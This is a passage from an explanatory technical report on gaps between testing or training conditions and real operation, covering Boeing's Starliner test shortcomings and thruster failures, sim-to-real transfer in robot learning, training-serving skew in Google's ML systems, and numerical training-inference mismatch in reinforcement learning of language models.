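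Boeing denied that it had taken shortcuts. The *Orlando Sentinel* had reported that members of NASA's safety advisory panel were surprised to learn that Boeing had not run a full end-to-end test with the Atlas V. *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* (Weitering, 2020) quotes Mulholland's reply that Boeing had tested extensively with the launch vehicle in laboratories in Denver and Houston. He said that a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, so the team thought it more logical to test the mission in "chunks", and at the time considered those tests adequate and comprehensive. He added that the approach was not unique to Boeing.

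Engineers can repeat short tests often and use them to try many different failures. A full run takes too long to repeat after every software change, but that does not justify skipping it before launch. The clock error would have appeared about half an hour after lift-off, so Boeing did not need a 25-hour run to find it. According to the Press Herald, Mulholland conceded that complete tests with actual flight equipment would have caught both mistakes.

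A complete run with the faulty emulator would probably have missed the jet map error, just as the short test did. A short test with the real controller would have revealed that error but not the clock error.

Before Starliner's second uncrewed flight, Boeing ran a five-day simulation of the entire mission in its Houston laboratory. Preparing the simulation took much longer than running it. According to SciTechDaily, the team needed several months to prepare the hardware, software and simulated sensor data, and did weeks of dry runs.

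NASA also accepted some of the blame. Steve Stich, who managed its commercial crew programme, said that the agency had spent more time on SpaceX because its approach to software was newer, and perhaps too little on Boeing's familiar methods. The Ariane project had also trusted too much in what was familiar. SpaceNews reported that Kathy Lueders, then head of human spaceflight at NASA, said the problems had been "across interfaces". The clock error arose between the rocket and the capsule, and the jet map error between the controller and the rest of the spacecraft. Tests of single parts are least likely to find such errors.

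Controllers and astronauts trained for Starliner in a simulator that ran flight software, but many of its hardware models had low fidelity. Dempsey and colleagues warn that the software in such a simulator can lag behind the version planned for flight, and that trainers need to track the differences. Nobody has linked such a lag to the errors of December 2019.

### Thrusters outside their tested range

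Hardware tests are also stand-ins for flight. In a qualification test, engineers expose a part to the temperatures and loads they expect it to meet in flight, then approve it for that range. They learn little from the test about how the part will behave outside that range.

On 5 June 2024, Starliner launched with its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the station, five thrusters in the service module shut off and the spacecraft temporarily lost the ability to move forward. Four thrusters recovered and Starliner docked. NASA brought it back empty that September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

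NASA's investigation report, published in February 2026 with many technical passages blacked out, indicates that the qualification tests for Starliner's thrusters did not match flight conditions. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the report's finding that tests before the 2019 flight had already shown a risk of thermal conditions that "could exceed qualification limits". NASA accepted the risk of thruster problems for the crewed flight without resolving the thermal risk. One of the three root causes the investigators named was inadequate systems engineering at Boeing, which left the thrusters operating outside their qualification ranges.

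It is less certain that the gap in testing explains the five failures. According to SpaceQ (2026), investigators thought the most probable factors were that some of the oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn, had turned to vapour, that Teflon parts in the valves had deformed and restricted the flow, and that the guidance system's firing commands had put mechanical demands on the thrusters. Heat could plausibly have contributed to the first two. But the technical investigation was still under way in February 2026, and the blacked-out passages make it hard for outsiders to compare the test conditions with the flight in detail.

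After the failures, engineers ran a more realistic test. In July 2024, at White Sands in New Mexico, they fired a new thruster more than 1,000 times in a sequence that simulated the flight from launch to docking, according to Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024). Stars and Stripes (2024) reports that they also reproduced the conditions expected on the way home. Such a test was therefore possible on the ground, though choosing the right firing sequence is easier after a flight has recorded one. The investigators recommended qualification tests that better represent the mission's conditions.

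Unlike the software errors, the thruster problem involved a mismatch that engineers had evidence of before a crew flew. Thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed flights. In 2019, ten failed after the clock error led to excessive firing, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). Engineers could attribute those failures to the clock error, which may have made it easier to overlook a weakness in the thrusters themselves. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the investigations of the earlier flights had often stopped before finding the direct cause or accepted a problem as unexplained, Aerospace America reported. He also said that NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until the propulsion system was fully qualified.

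## Robot controllers trained in simulation

Many robot controllers learn their behaviour in a physics simulator, whereas the Ariane and Starliner engineers wrote their software themselves and used stand-ins to test it. A training program tries out movements in the simulator and keeps the ones that score well, which fits the controller to the simulator, including its errors. The controller often performs worse on the physical machine, and engineers call this loss the *sim-to-real gap*.

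### Why robots learn in simulators

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) explains that a complex skill can take weeks or months of practice on a real robot, and that a half-trained controller may make sudden, chaotic movements. The paper's simulator of a four-legged robot ran about a thousand times faster than real time on a desktop computer, and no training session took more than eleven hours.

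Some skills need far more practice than a physical robot could withstand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller at OpenAI that trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The team had to redesign a pulley in the real hand's wrist because its tendon kept wearing out.

### What differs on the real machine

Most simulators assume that a motor delivers turning force instantly and in exact proportion to the command, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. Real motors lag behind the command, and their gears have some play. The manufacturer's built-in software may also smooth or limit commands in ways the robot's builders cannot inspect.

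A short delay can make a good controller fail. Suppose the steering in the lane-keeping example from the start of this report acts one step late, so that each correction is based on the previous step's error. With b = 1 and K = 1, the controller that removed the whole error in one step without the delay now produces errors of 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and so on, and the car never settles.

Friction is hard to measure, and it changes as parts wear or warm up and with how fast surfaces slide over each other. Contact is even harder, because real materials deform under pressure, and a foot on the ground can stick, slip or lift off from moment to moment. To save computing time, simulators replace this behavior with simple rules, such as contact at a few points. The physics engine that Akkaya and colleagues used lets solid shapes overlap slightly when they press together.

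Simulated sensors often have random errors of a fixed typical size. A real depth camera has errors that depend on the distance and the surface, and it tends to lose data at the edges of objects. Real errors can also persist from one reading to the next, so a controller that learned to average out independent errors may still be wrong.

### How training exploits simulator errors

A simulator error does more damage if it makes a bad behaviour look good. Suppose a training program can find 1,000 ways for a robot to walk. With 999 of them, the robot walks at up to 1 metre per second, both in the simulator and on a real floor. The remaining gait reaches 1.3 metres per second in the simulator because the robot presses a foot slightly into the floor and is propelled when the physics engine pushes the foot back out. On a real floor, this gait makes the robot fall. An engineer choosing at random would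 almost never pick it, but a training program that finds it will keep it because it scores highest.

Researchers say that a controller exploits its simulator when it scores well by taking advantage of an error in the simulation. A search for high scores can produce this behavior without any intention. The problem resembles the selection bias that Muratore, Gienger and Peters described, but here the error is systematic, so repeating the simulation does not expose it. Engineers commonly subtract points for large or abrupt commands, so that some of these tricks no longer improve the score.

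The OpenAI hand project measured how misleading a simulator score can be. It used a neural network to estimate the position and orientation of a Rubik's cube from three camera images. The project trained one version of the network on simulated images with a fixed appearance, and another on images with varied lighting, colours and camera positions.

| Training images | Orientation error in simulation | Orientation error on real images |
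|---|---|---|
| Fixed appearance | 3.95° | 128.83° |
| Varied appearance | 6.52° | 7.81° |

A random guess would be off by about 127° on average, so the network with the better simulator score had learned nothing useful about the orientation of real cubes. It presumably relied on details of the simulated images that real images lacked.

### Making the simulator match

One response is to correct the simulator before training. In *system identification*, engineers record how the real machine moves and choose the simulator's parameters to reproduce the recording. Let s_t be the robot's state at step t (its position and speed, for example), a_t the command, and f the simulator's prediction of the next state. The parameters ξ are quantities such as masses and friction, and the engineers look for

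ξ* = argmin over ξ of Σ ‖s_{t+1} − f(s_t, a_t; ξ)‖²

This is the set of parameters with the smallest total squared prediction error. In the lane-keeping example, one measurement is enough to find b. If the car is at 10 and a correction of −10 moves it to −12, then b = (−12 − 10)/(−10) = 2.2. The engineer can set K = 1/2.2, or about 0.45, and remove the error in one step.

The method works only if the simulator has the right form. If the steering acts one step late, the first correction does not move the car at all, and the same calculation gives b = 0, but no value of b can represent a delay. Engineers then have to add the delay to the simulator or learn it from data.

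In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues combined standard physics with a small neural network to simulate ANYmal, a robot the size of a medium dog. Standard physics describes the robot's body well because it consists of rigid parts on good bearings. The 12 joints are harder to model because each has a spring between the motor and the leg, as well as several layers of control software. The team therefore trained the network to predict each joint's torque, or turning force, from the joint's speed and its distance from the commanded position, both at the current moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier.

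The data took less than four minutes to collect. The robot moved its feet up and down at many speeds while people pushed it. Recording its 12 joints 400 times a second produced more than a million samples. On recordings not used in training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of a perfect, instantaneous motor.

The team trained walking controllers by the same procedure with three motor models. With the perfect-motor model, the real robot fell before completing a step. It also fell with a conventional model that engineers had tuned by hand for more than a week. In both cases the legs shook violently, which the team attributed to delays. With the learned model, the robot followed joystick commands for five minutes without falling. Another controller ran at 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 metres per second on the real robot, whose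 previous record was 1.2. After the team relaxed a limit on joint speed, a third controller got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions tested.

The walking comparison changed only the motor model, so it is good evidence that the motors were the main obstacle. Besides matching the simulation to the real robot, the team trained on 30 simulated robots with slightly different masses and dimensions, because they expected errors of up to about 20% in their estimates of the robot's mass properties.

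### Training across many simulators

With domain randomisation, the program does not maximise J(π; ξ) for a single ξ. It looks for the behaviour with the best average score:

π* = argmax over π of E[J(π; ξ)], with ξ drawn at random from a distribution p(ξ)

Each training episode uses newly drawn simulator parameters, ξ. If the distribution they are drawn from includes values close to the real machine's, the controller has already trained in similar conditions.

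In the lane-keeping example, suppose b can be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.2. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − bK. To keep the magnitude of this factor as small as possible in the worst case, K must make it equal at both ends of the range, so 1 − 0.8K = 2.2K − 1. This gives K = 0.667, which keeps the magnitude at or below 0.47 for every b in the range. The table gives the two controllers' scores when the car starts 10 units off centre.

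| Real value of b | J with K = 1 | J with K = 0.667 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −4.2 | −27.8 |
| 1 | 0 | −12.5 |
| 1.5 | −33.3 | 0 |
| 2.2 | falls without limit | −27.8 |

If b is really 1, the more robust K = 0.667 leaves a third of the error after each step, whereas K = 1 leaves none. K = 0.667 protects against the worst case, while domain randomisation maximises average performance. If every b in the range is equally likely, a K of about 0.63 gives the best average, which is nearly the same controller.

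A controller with memory can avoid much of this loss in performance. After its first correction, it can work out b from how far the car moved and use the ideal K from the second step on. Akkaya and colleagues believe that their controller learned to adapt similarly, because its network could retain information from earlier steps and the simulators varied too much for it to memorise a solution for each.

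*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 completely randomising the parts of a simulator that have no basis in reality and randomising the rest slightly. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues applied the idea to camera images. They trained a network to locate simple shapes on a table using crude simulated pictures with random colours, patterns and lights. On real photographs, the network was accurate to about 1.5 cm, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

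OpenAI's robot hand was a harder test, because the fingers had to keep hold of a moving object. In one task, the hand turned a block to a series of random orientations until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. Akkaya and colleagues compared manually set ranges of simulator parameters with ranges that a program widened during training. The program began with a single simulator based on measurements of the real hand. It regularly fixed one parameter at the edge of its range and tested the controller there. The program widened the range if the controller did well enough and narrowed it if the controller did badly.

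| Ranges used in training | Mean successes in simulation (500 trials) | Mean successes on the real hand (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Widened automatically, longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two controllers trained for almost the same time, with the same settings apart from the ranges. The one with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation, partly because the test used those ranges. On the real hand, the other controller did about five times as well. Each controller had only ten trials, but the gap is large compared with the standard errors (1.1 and 3.6).

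The team also retested a controller from its 2018 project, which had averaged 18.8 successes then and now averaged 4.0. Since then the team had extended the rubber on the fingertips, rerouted cables and adjusted the motors' force limits, and it presumed that changes like these had caused the drop. If so, the hardware had drifted outside the range covered by the 2018 randomisation.

### Correcting the simulator from real runs

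Randomisation can make a controller too cautious for fast movements, and system identification can adjust only the parameters that a simulator already has. Since 2025, several groups have tried to overcome both limits by running a controller on the real robot, using the recordings to learn where the simulator is wrong, and training again.

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, did this with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.35 metres tall. They first trained controllers in simulation to imitate human movements from videos. Then they ran the controllers on the real robot and recorded its motion. When they replayed the recorded commands in the simulator, the simulated robot drifted away from the real one's path. A second network learned a correction to each command that brought the two paths closer together:

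s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t + Δ(s_t, a_t))

Here f is the unchanged simulator and Δ is the learned correction. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, Δ weakens the leg commands so that the simulated robot fails to jump, as the real one does. The team then kept Δ fixed and continued training the controller in the corrected simulator. The finished controller ran on the real robot without Δ, since the real motors already have the weakness that Δ reproduces.

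On the real robot, the average position error of the body fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm in a kick, or 18%. It fell from 159 to 112 mm, or 30%, in a basketball player's one-legged celebration, which was not used to train the correction. The paper's conclusion reports reductions in tracking error of up to 52.7%, but that figure is not typical of these position errors. The real-robot test compared the new controller only with the uncorrected one, which had already been trained with some randomisation.

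For comparisons with other methods, the team used a second simulator in place of the real robot. They replayed its commands in the first simulator and measured the difference in body position:

| Correction | After 0.25 seconds | After 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 mm | 80.8 mm |
| Fitted parameters (system identification) | 19.4 mm | 77.6 mm |
| Learned correction to the commands | 19.9 mm | 37.9 mm |

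After a quarter of a second, the methods performed equally well. After a full second, the learned correction had halved the error, while fitting the parameters had barely reduced it. This suggests that the parameters the team chose to fit did not account for much of the difference between the simulation and the real robot. Adding random noise to the commands during training also improved the controllers, but less than the learned correction did.

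While the team was collecting data on the real robots, fast movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recordings, so the team collected 100 and corrected only the ankles, where a mechanical linkage is especially hard to simulate. The team also needed a motion-capture system to track the robot, which limits the method to places that have one.

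Work from 2026 tries to reduce these demands or make the correction more precise. *QuadVerse* (2026) uses about ten minutes of recordings from a four-legged robot on rough ground. It adjusts the simulated terrain first, because otherwise the network would treat errors caused by the ground as motor errors. It also caps the size of each correction. *Contact-UAN* (2026), on humanoids, gives its correction network only information about how well each joint follows its commands, which makes the network less likely to memorise the particular recordings.

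Different simulator errors need corrections in different places. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) distinguishes three options for legged robots. Engineers can change fixed parameters such as joint friction, adjust the commanded joint positions as Gao and colleagues did, or correct the motor torque directly, a thousand times a second. Correcting the torque suits effects such as a motor reaching its maximum force, which changing the command cannot always reproduce.

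All these learned corrections depend on what the robot can record. *World Translation* (2026) points out that they generally assume the robot's recent observations contain enough information to infer any hidden causes. A motor that weakens as it heats up could break this assumption if the robot has no temperature sensor. The recordings also cover only movements that the first controller could already perform, so the correction may be wrong for new ones. The celebration is encouraging evidence that a correction can work for new movements, but it is only one example.

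### Differences nobody thought to vary

Randomisation prepares a controller for changes in the parameters the engineer chose to vary. In the lane-keeping example, K = 0.667 works for every b from 0.8 to 2.2, but only if the steering acts at once. With a delay of one step, the car settles only if b is below 1.5. At b = 2.2, its successive positions are 10, 10, −4.7, −19.3, −12.5, 15.9 and 34.2, and the swings keep growing. The engineer would not have found this problem by trying more values of b in the simulator. If the engineer had also varied the delay, training would have favoured a K below 0.45, which makes the car settle in every case, though more slowly.

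Tobin and colleagues trained a model to locate an object on a table, using simulated pictures that normally included other objects too. When they deliberately left the other objects out, the error on real photographs of a single object rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm. On real photographs with other objects on the table, it rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Testing only on photographs of a single object would therefore have missed the problem.

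In OpenAI's earlier project with the hand, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), training with the full set of variations gave a median of 13 successes in a row. The median fell to 2 when the team left out either the variation in ordinary physics or the added physical effects that the simulator lacked, such as delays and play in the motors. With no variation at all, it was 0.

In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot arm had to put a banana on a plate. One model, Pi 0.5, succeeded in five of ten attempts on a real robot after training with varied backgrounds, lighting and object positions. It succeeded once when trained without the variation in position, and four times when trained without the variation in lighting. An engineer who had concentrated on lighting would therefore have worked on the wrong difference. With ten attempts per setting, however, a difference of one success could easily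 be chance.

Engineers can try to prepare a controller for effects missing from the simulator by adding disturbances that represent no particular effect. Akkaya and colleagues disturbed the simulated hand with randomly generated networks, hoping to cover physical effects they had not modelled. A controller sometimes also tolerates a change that its training did not include. ANYmal's controllers kept working for more than three months, even after the team fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff as the original. The team could not have known this from the simulator, because its motor model came from recordings with the old spring.

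## Models computed one way in training and another way in use

Training and use can differ even in software, which is easier to copy than the physics a robot simulator must imitate. Engineers often write two programs that should compute the same quantity, one for training and one for use. If the results differ, the model works with numbers it did not train on. In the 2010s, Google's engineers found such differences in the inputs to their prediction models. Since 2025, researchers have studied a related problem in the reinforcement learning of language models, where small differences between the probabilities the two programs calculate can ruin a training run.

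### Training-serving skew

*Serving* means using a trained model to answer live requests. *Training-serving skew* is a difference between how a system computes a model's inputs or outputs in training and in serving. Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues (2018) write in *Data Infrastructure for Machine Learning* that this skew is common in working systems and can arise when separate code produces the training data and the serving data.

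Engineers write separate code for training and use because a training program reads billions of stored records and can take hours, while an app store has to rank its apps within tens of milliseconds. Let r be a raw record, such as one visit to the store, and let g_train and g_serve be the two programs that turn it into inputs for the model f. Engineers fit f to g_train(r), but users receive f(g_serve(r)). When engineers test the model on held-back records, they still use g_train, so they can get a good score even if g_serve is wrong.

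One Google product used a model to improve how apps collected feedback from their users. One of the model's text inputs was in camel case in training, as in "photoEditor", but in lower case in serving, as in "photoeditor". *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017), which describes Google's machine learning platform, explains that such systems commonly give each frequent text value its own ID number and attach learned weights to that number. They drop other values or assign them numbers from a fixed set. A model trained only on "photoEditor" could therefore not apply what it had learned to "photoeditor". The product team converted the training text to lower case, and the model's quality measurably improved.

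Google Play, the company's app store, had a similar problem with missing inputs. Its ranking model was trained on hundreds of billions of examples. When the team compared logs from the model in use with training data from the same day, it found a few inputs that were always present in the training data but always missing from the logs. In an A/B experiment, which gives different users different versions at the same time, correcting this mismatch raised the rate of app installs on the store's main landing page by 2%.

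In the case study, Baylor and colleagues attribute this gain to the removal of the skew, in the abstract to "improved data and model analysis", and in the conclusion to the deployment of the whole platform. The experiment supports only the first and narrowest of these claims. Its evidence is still better than that from most of the accidents in this report, because the two versions ran side by side. But the result is a single figure, published without a margin of error by the company that built the platform.

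### Comparing served inputs with training inputs

The most direct way to find skew is to compare individual examples. Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* summarises how Google did this in 2019. The serving system logged a sample of the model's inputs. A validation program then matched each logged example with the training example that had the same key, such as a request number, and compared each input in the pair. This method, called a key-join, can find subtle errors. For example, both programs may look up the number of clicks on a video so far in a database, but the training program does so a day later and gets a higher number.

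Engineers can also compare the data in bulk, which works without matching keys. For each value v of an input, let P_train(v) be its share of the training data and P_serve(v) its share of the serving data. Google's measure of skew is the largest difference for any single value:

d = max over v of |P_train(v) − P_serve(v)|

Suppose an input is set to the error code −1 when a database fails, and −1 makes up 0.1% of the training values but 6% of the served values. If no other value's share changes as much, d is 5.9 percentage points, and the engineer knows to look for the source of the −1s.

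Statisticians have more general measures, but Google's teams found them hard to use. According to Colyer, the teams did not really understand what a Kullback–Leibler divergence (an average difference between log-probabilities) meant, so they could not choose a sensible threshold. They could understand a rule that no value's share may change by more than 1%. Breck and colleagues add that the chi-squared test, a standard test of whether distributions differ, gives many false alarms on very large datasets, where small drift is normal.

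The simple measure misses some errors. If an input has 1,000 equally common text values and all of them switch from camel case to lower case, each value's share changes by only 0.1 percentage points, and a 1% threshold raises no alarm. Google's system could still catch this by checking the data against a *schema*, a list of the values and types that the engineers expect. Only the key-join would find a bug that swaps values between users, because the shares would not change and every value would still be valid.

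### Logging what the model received

The usual remedy for skew is to save the inputs during serving and train the next model on them. Once the outcome is known (the user installed the app, say), a program adds it to the saved inputs to make a training example. The training data then contains g_serve(r) itself, so nobody has to write a second program to reproduce it.

Logging makes training agree with serving, but both can still be wrong. Colyer describes an outage at Google in which a request for data began to fail for some examples and returned −1. The input was an integer for which −1 was a valid value, so nothing looked wrong. The faulty inputs went into the next training set, and the model learned to expect them and did worse on the affected examples. Training and serving agreed because they contained the same error, as Starliner's software and its emulator did.

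Logs are also incomplete. If a system scores 100 videos and shows the user ten, the other 90 get no clicks, whatever their quality. A new input has no logged history, so engineers must either wait for logs to accumulate or reconstruct past values with separate code, which can bring the skew back.

Another remedy is to use the same program in training and in use. Google's platform exports the steps that transform the data as part of the trained model, so serving applies the same steps as training. This prevents errors like the camel case one if the change of case is one of those steps. It would not restore inputs that never reached the model, as in the Google Play example.

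In 2026, companies commonly combine these methods, sharing the transformation code, logging live inputs and monitoring how the distributions change. Many also keep a feature store, a database that supplies the same precomputed inputs to training and serving. These tools only help if teams use them. When Baylor and colleagues at Google first offered automatic checks on new models, no product team had asked for them and few turned them on. Teams became eager to use them after a failure that the checks would have prevented.

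### Two engines running the same language model

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, it writes several responses to a problem and a program scores them, for instance by checking the answer to a maths question. The trainer then changes the model's weights to make the tokens in better responses more likely. Writing the responses takes a lot of compute, so most systems use a fast *inference engine* for it, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute the update with a separate *training engine*, such as FSDP or Megatron.

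Yao, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) reported that the training and inference engines assign different probabilities to the same tokens, although both load the same weights and should produce the same ones. In a model with 32 billion parameters, some tokens had a probability of 1 in the inference engine and 0 in the training engine. vLLM also did not directly return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled tokens from, which added another discrepancy.

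This report made the problem widely known, but the developers of the MiniMax-M1 model had already observed that such differences destabilise training, according to *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The developers had responded by computing the model's last layer more precisely.

Extreme disagreements are rare, but ordinary ones can still change the text a model generates. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an answer to a competition problem. After the words "The problem states", the inference engine continued with "that". With the same weights, the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

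### The importance ratio

Let μ(y) be the probability that the inference engine writes response y, and π(y) the probability that the training engine assigns to it. Let G(y) be the change to the weights that the trainer would make after seeing y. The trainer is meant to make the average change Σ π(y)G(y), but the responses come from the inference engine, so it makes Σ μ(y)G(y). Multiplying and dividing by μ(y) shows how to correct this:

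Σ π(y)G(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · G(y)

The trainer can therefore use the inference engine's responses if it multiplies each change by the *importance ratio* ρ = π(y)/μ(y). This method, importance sampling, gives the right result on average, provided that the inference engine can produce every response the training engine considers possible. But the result can be very noisy, as a case with only two possible responses shows:

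| Response | Inference engine, μ | Training engine, π | Exact ratio | Ratio capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 2 |

Response B appears once in 100 samples and then counts ten times. A batch without B ignores it, and a batch with two Bs gives it far too much influence. *Truncated importance sampling*, the correction that Yao and colleagues proposed, replaces ρ with

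min(ρ, C)

where C is a fixed cap, often 2 or 3. In the example, the cap reduces the variance of the weights from 0.82 to 0.01. In exchange, the trainer gives B only a fifth of the influence it should have, so the update is no longer right on average. A related method, masking, discards any sample whose ratio exceeds C.

The noise gets worse with length. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its ratio is the product of the tokens' ratios. If δ_t is the difference between the two engines' log-probabilities for token t, then

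ρ = exp(δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_T)

If δ_t is always 0.001, each token's probability differs by about 0.1%. The ratio is then e¹, or about 2.7, after 1,000 tokens and e¹⁰, or about 22,000, after 10,000 tokens. Reasoning models often write responses of 10,000 tokens.

A steady difference in one direction is the worst case. If differences of 0.001 were positive or negative at random, they would largely cancel, and the ratio after 10,000 tokens would usually be between 0.8 and 1.2. Real differences do not cancel completely. In a related kind of training, *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports an average mismatch of 0.0008 per token for an unmodified vLLM. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the tokens that the engine picks have, on average, a log-probability 0.0008 lower in the trainer. Over 10,000 tokens, the log-ratio would average −8, which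 corresponds to a ratio of 0.0003. The ratios must still average 1, so most long responses would count for almost nothing and a few would count very heavily.

Yao and colleagues therefore correct each token separately, using its ratio π(y_t)/μ(y_t) given the text before it. These ratios stay much closer to 1. But they correct only the choice of the next token, not the probability of the earlier text, so some bias remains even without a cap.

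### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change the result. Most language models train in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 and rounds to BF16, it gets 1, and adding 0.003 again still gives 1. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1, it gets 1.0078. Real engines often keep intermediate sums in a more precise format, so their errors are smaller, but a model performs billions of such operations for each token.

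The two engines add numbers in different orders for several reasons. The inference engine generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes a whole response in parallel. They also use different kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor, and may divide the work among processors differently.

Even a single engine can give different results for the same request. Willison (2025) quotes a post by the AI company Thinking Machines that attributes this mainly to the load on the server. The engine groups requests that arrive together, and the size of the group affects the order in which a kernel adds numbers. A user can therefore get a different answer because other people are using the system at the same time. *Batch-invariant* kernels keep the order the same for every group size but run somewhat slower.

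*Mixture-of-experts* models can turn a rounding error into a much larger difference in output. In each layer, a component called a router scores many small networks, the experts, and uses only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last spot among those chosen, a rounding error can change which one runs, and the two can produce very different outputs.

Ma and colleagues compared the two engines on about 20 million tokens generated by a 30-billion-parameter model. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed between the engines, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. The divergence between the engines' probabilities was 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 in a smaller model without experts.

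### More precise numbers

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed simply switching from BF16 to FP16 to reduce the mismatch, in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. FP16, an older 16-bit format, uses 10 bits for the fractional digits of a number, while BF16 uses 7. FP16's steps are therefore eight times finer, though it cannot hold numbers above about 66,000. In the example of 1 + 0.003 + 0.003, FP16 gives 1.0059 in either order. On long responses, the switch made the mismatch about 24 times smaller.

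The researchers tested the effect on training with 1,460 maths questions that a small model already answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. The model could evidently solve each question, so a sound training method should bring its accuracy close to 100%. They ran the main comparisons with two training libraries, so some rows in the table have two figures. GRPO is a common algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same question.

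| Method | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO in BF16, no correction | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO in BF16, truncated ratio for each token | 82% and 88% | Collapsed later |
| GRPO in BF16, masked ratio for each response | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain importance sampling in FP16 | 99% | Stable |

With FP16, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. FP16 did not make the original model noticeably better at maths, which suggests that the benefit came from closer agreement between the engines rather than better individual answers. In another run that supports this, Qi and colleagues kept BF16 for training but generated responses in a 32-bit format. Training was also stable, but generating the responses took nearly three times as long.

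FP16's main drawback is its smaller range. Very small gradients can round to zero, so trainers have to multiply them by a large factor and divide it out later. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that very large models might produce numbers too big for the format.

### Replaying the experts' choices

For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues record which experts the inference engine used for each token and make the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes the weight of each chosen expert itself, so the router can keep learning. This halved the divergence between the engine and the trainer to 0.00075 and made large differences on single tokens about ten times rarer.

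They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems for up to 180 steps, with one update per batch of responses:

| Method | Best average score on four maths tests | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| GRPO with truncated ratios | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| GRPO with replayed experts | 71.8 | None |
| GRPO with both | 70.1 | None |

Replay slowed training by 3.45%. It also prevented a collapse in a programming task, where the score rose from 31.8 to 38.6. Truncation added nothing once the experts matched, presumably because little mismatch was left to correct. Each row shows the best result of a single training run, so the 1.7-point difference between the last two rows may be due to chance. The collapses are less likely to be chance, because they recurred with another model and another task.

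### Two engines that agree exactly

None of these experiments fully separates the mismatch from other problems in reinforcement learning. FP16, for example, also changes how the trainer calculates gradients. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* offers the cleanest test, using an inference engine called VeXact whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. VeXact runs the trainer's version of the model with the same kernels and sums numbers in a fixed order.

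A 30-billion-parameter model was trained with a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch. When vLLM generated the responses, the model improved at first but declined after step 280, and its average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753. The final scores on separate competition problems were 0.067 with vLLM and 0.534 with VeXact. Only the engine differed, so the numerical mismatch was enough to cause the collapse.

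The experiments also suggest that the damage arises because the trainer improves the probabilities it calculates itself, and some of that improvement does not carry over to the engine that generates the responses. An update should make the tokens of a good response more likely and those of a bad response less likely. In the first ten steps of training a small model, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way when the probabilities came from vLLM, and none did with VeXact.

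Many training systems make several updates from the same batch and need to know how likely each token was when the inference engine generated it. They can take this probability from the engine or have the trainer recalculate it. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward fell to about 0.4 with the engine's probabilities and eventually to almost zero with the recalculated ones, but stayed around 0.93 with VeXact.

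In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues extended exact agreement to models split across several processors. An inference engine may split a model across more processors than the trainer does, which changes the order in which numbers are added even if every kernel is batch-invariant. Their method adds partial results in a fixed tree-shaped order, regardless of the number of processors. This eliminated the divergence between vLLM and the trainer and led to higher rewards than batch-invariant kernels alone.

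### Disagreements about the cause

Qi and colleagues call low precision the root cause of the mismatch, while Ma and colleagues consider routing the primary source of instability in mixture-of-experts models. These explanations are compatible, because BF16 makes the rounding errors large, the different order of operations makes the engines round differently, and the routers amplify the differences. Removing any one of these helps. Low precision cannot be the whole explanation, since two engines that perform identical operations in the same order will agree even in BF16.

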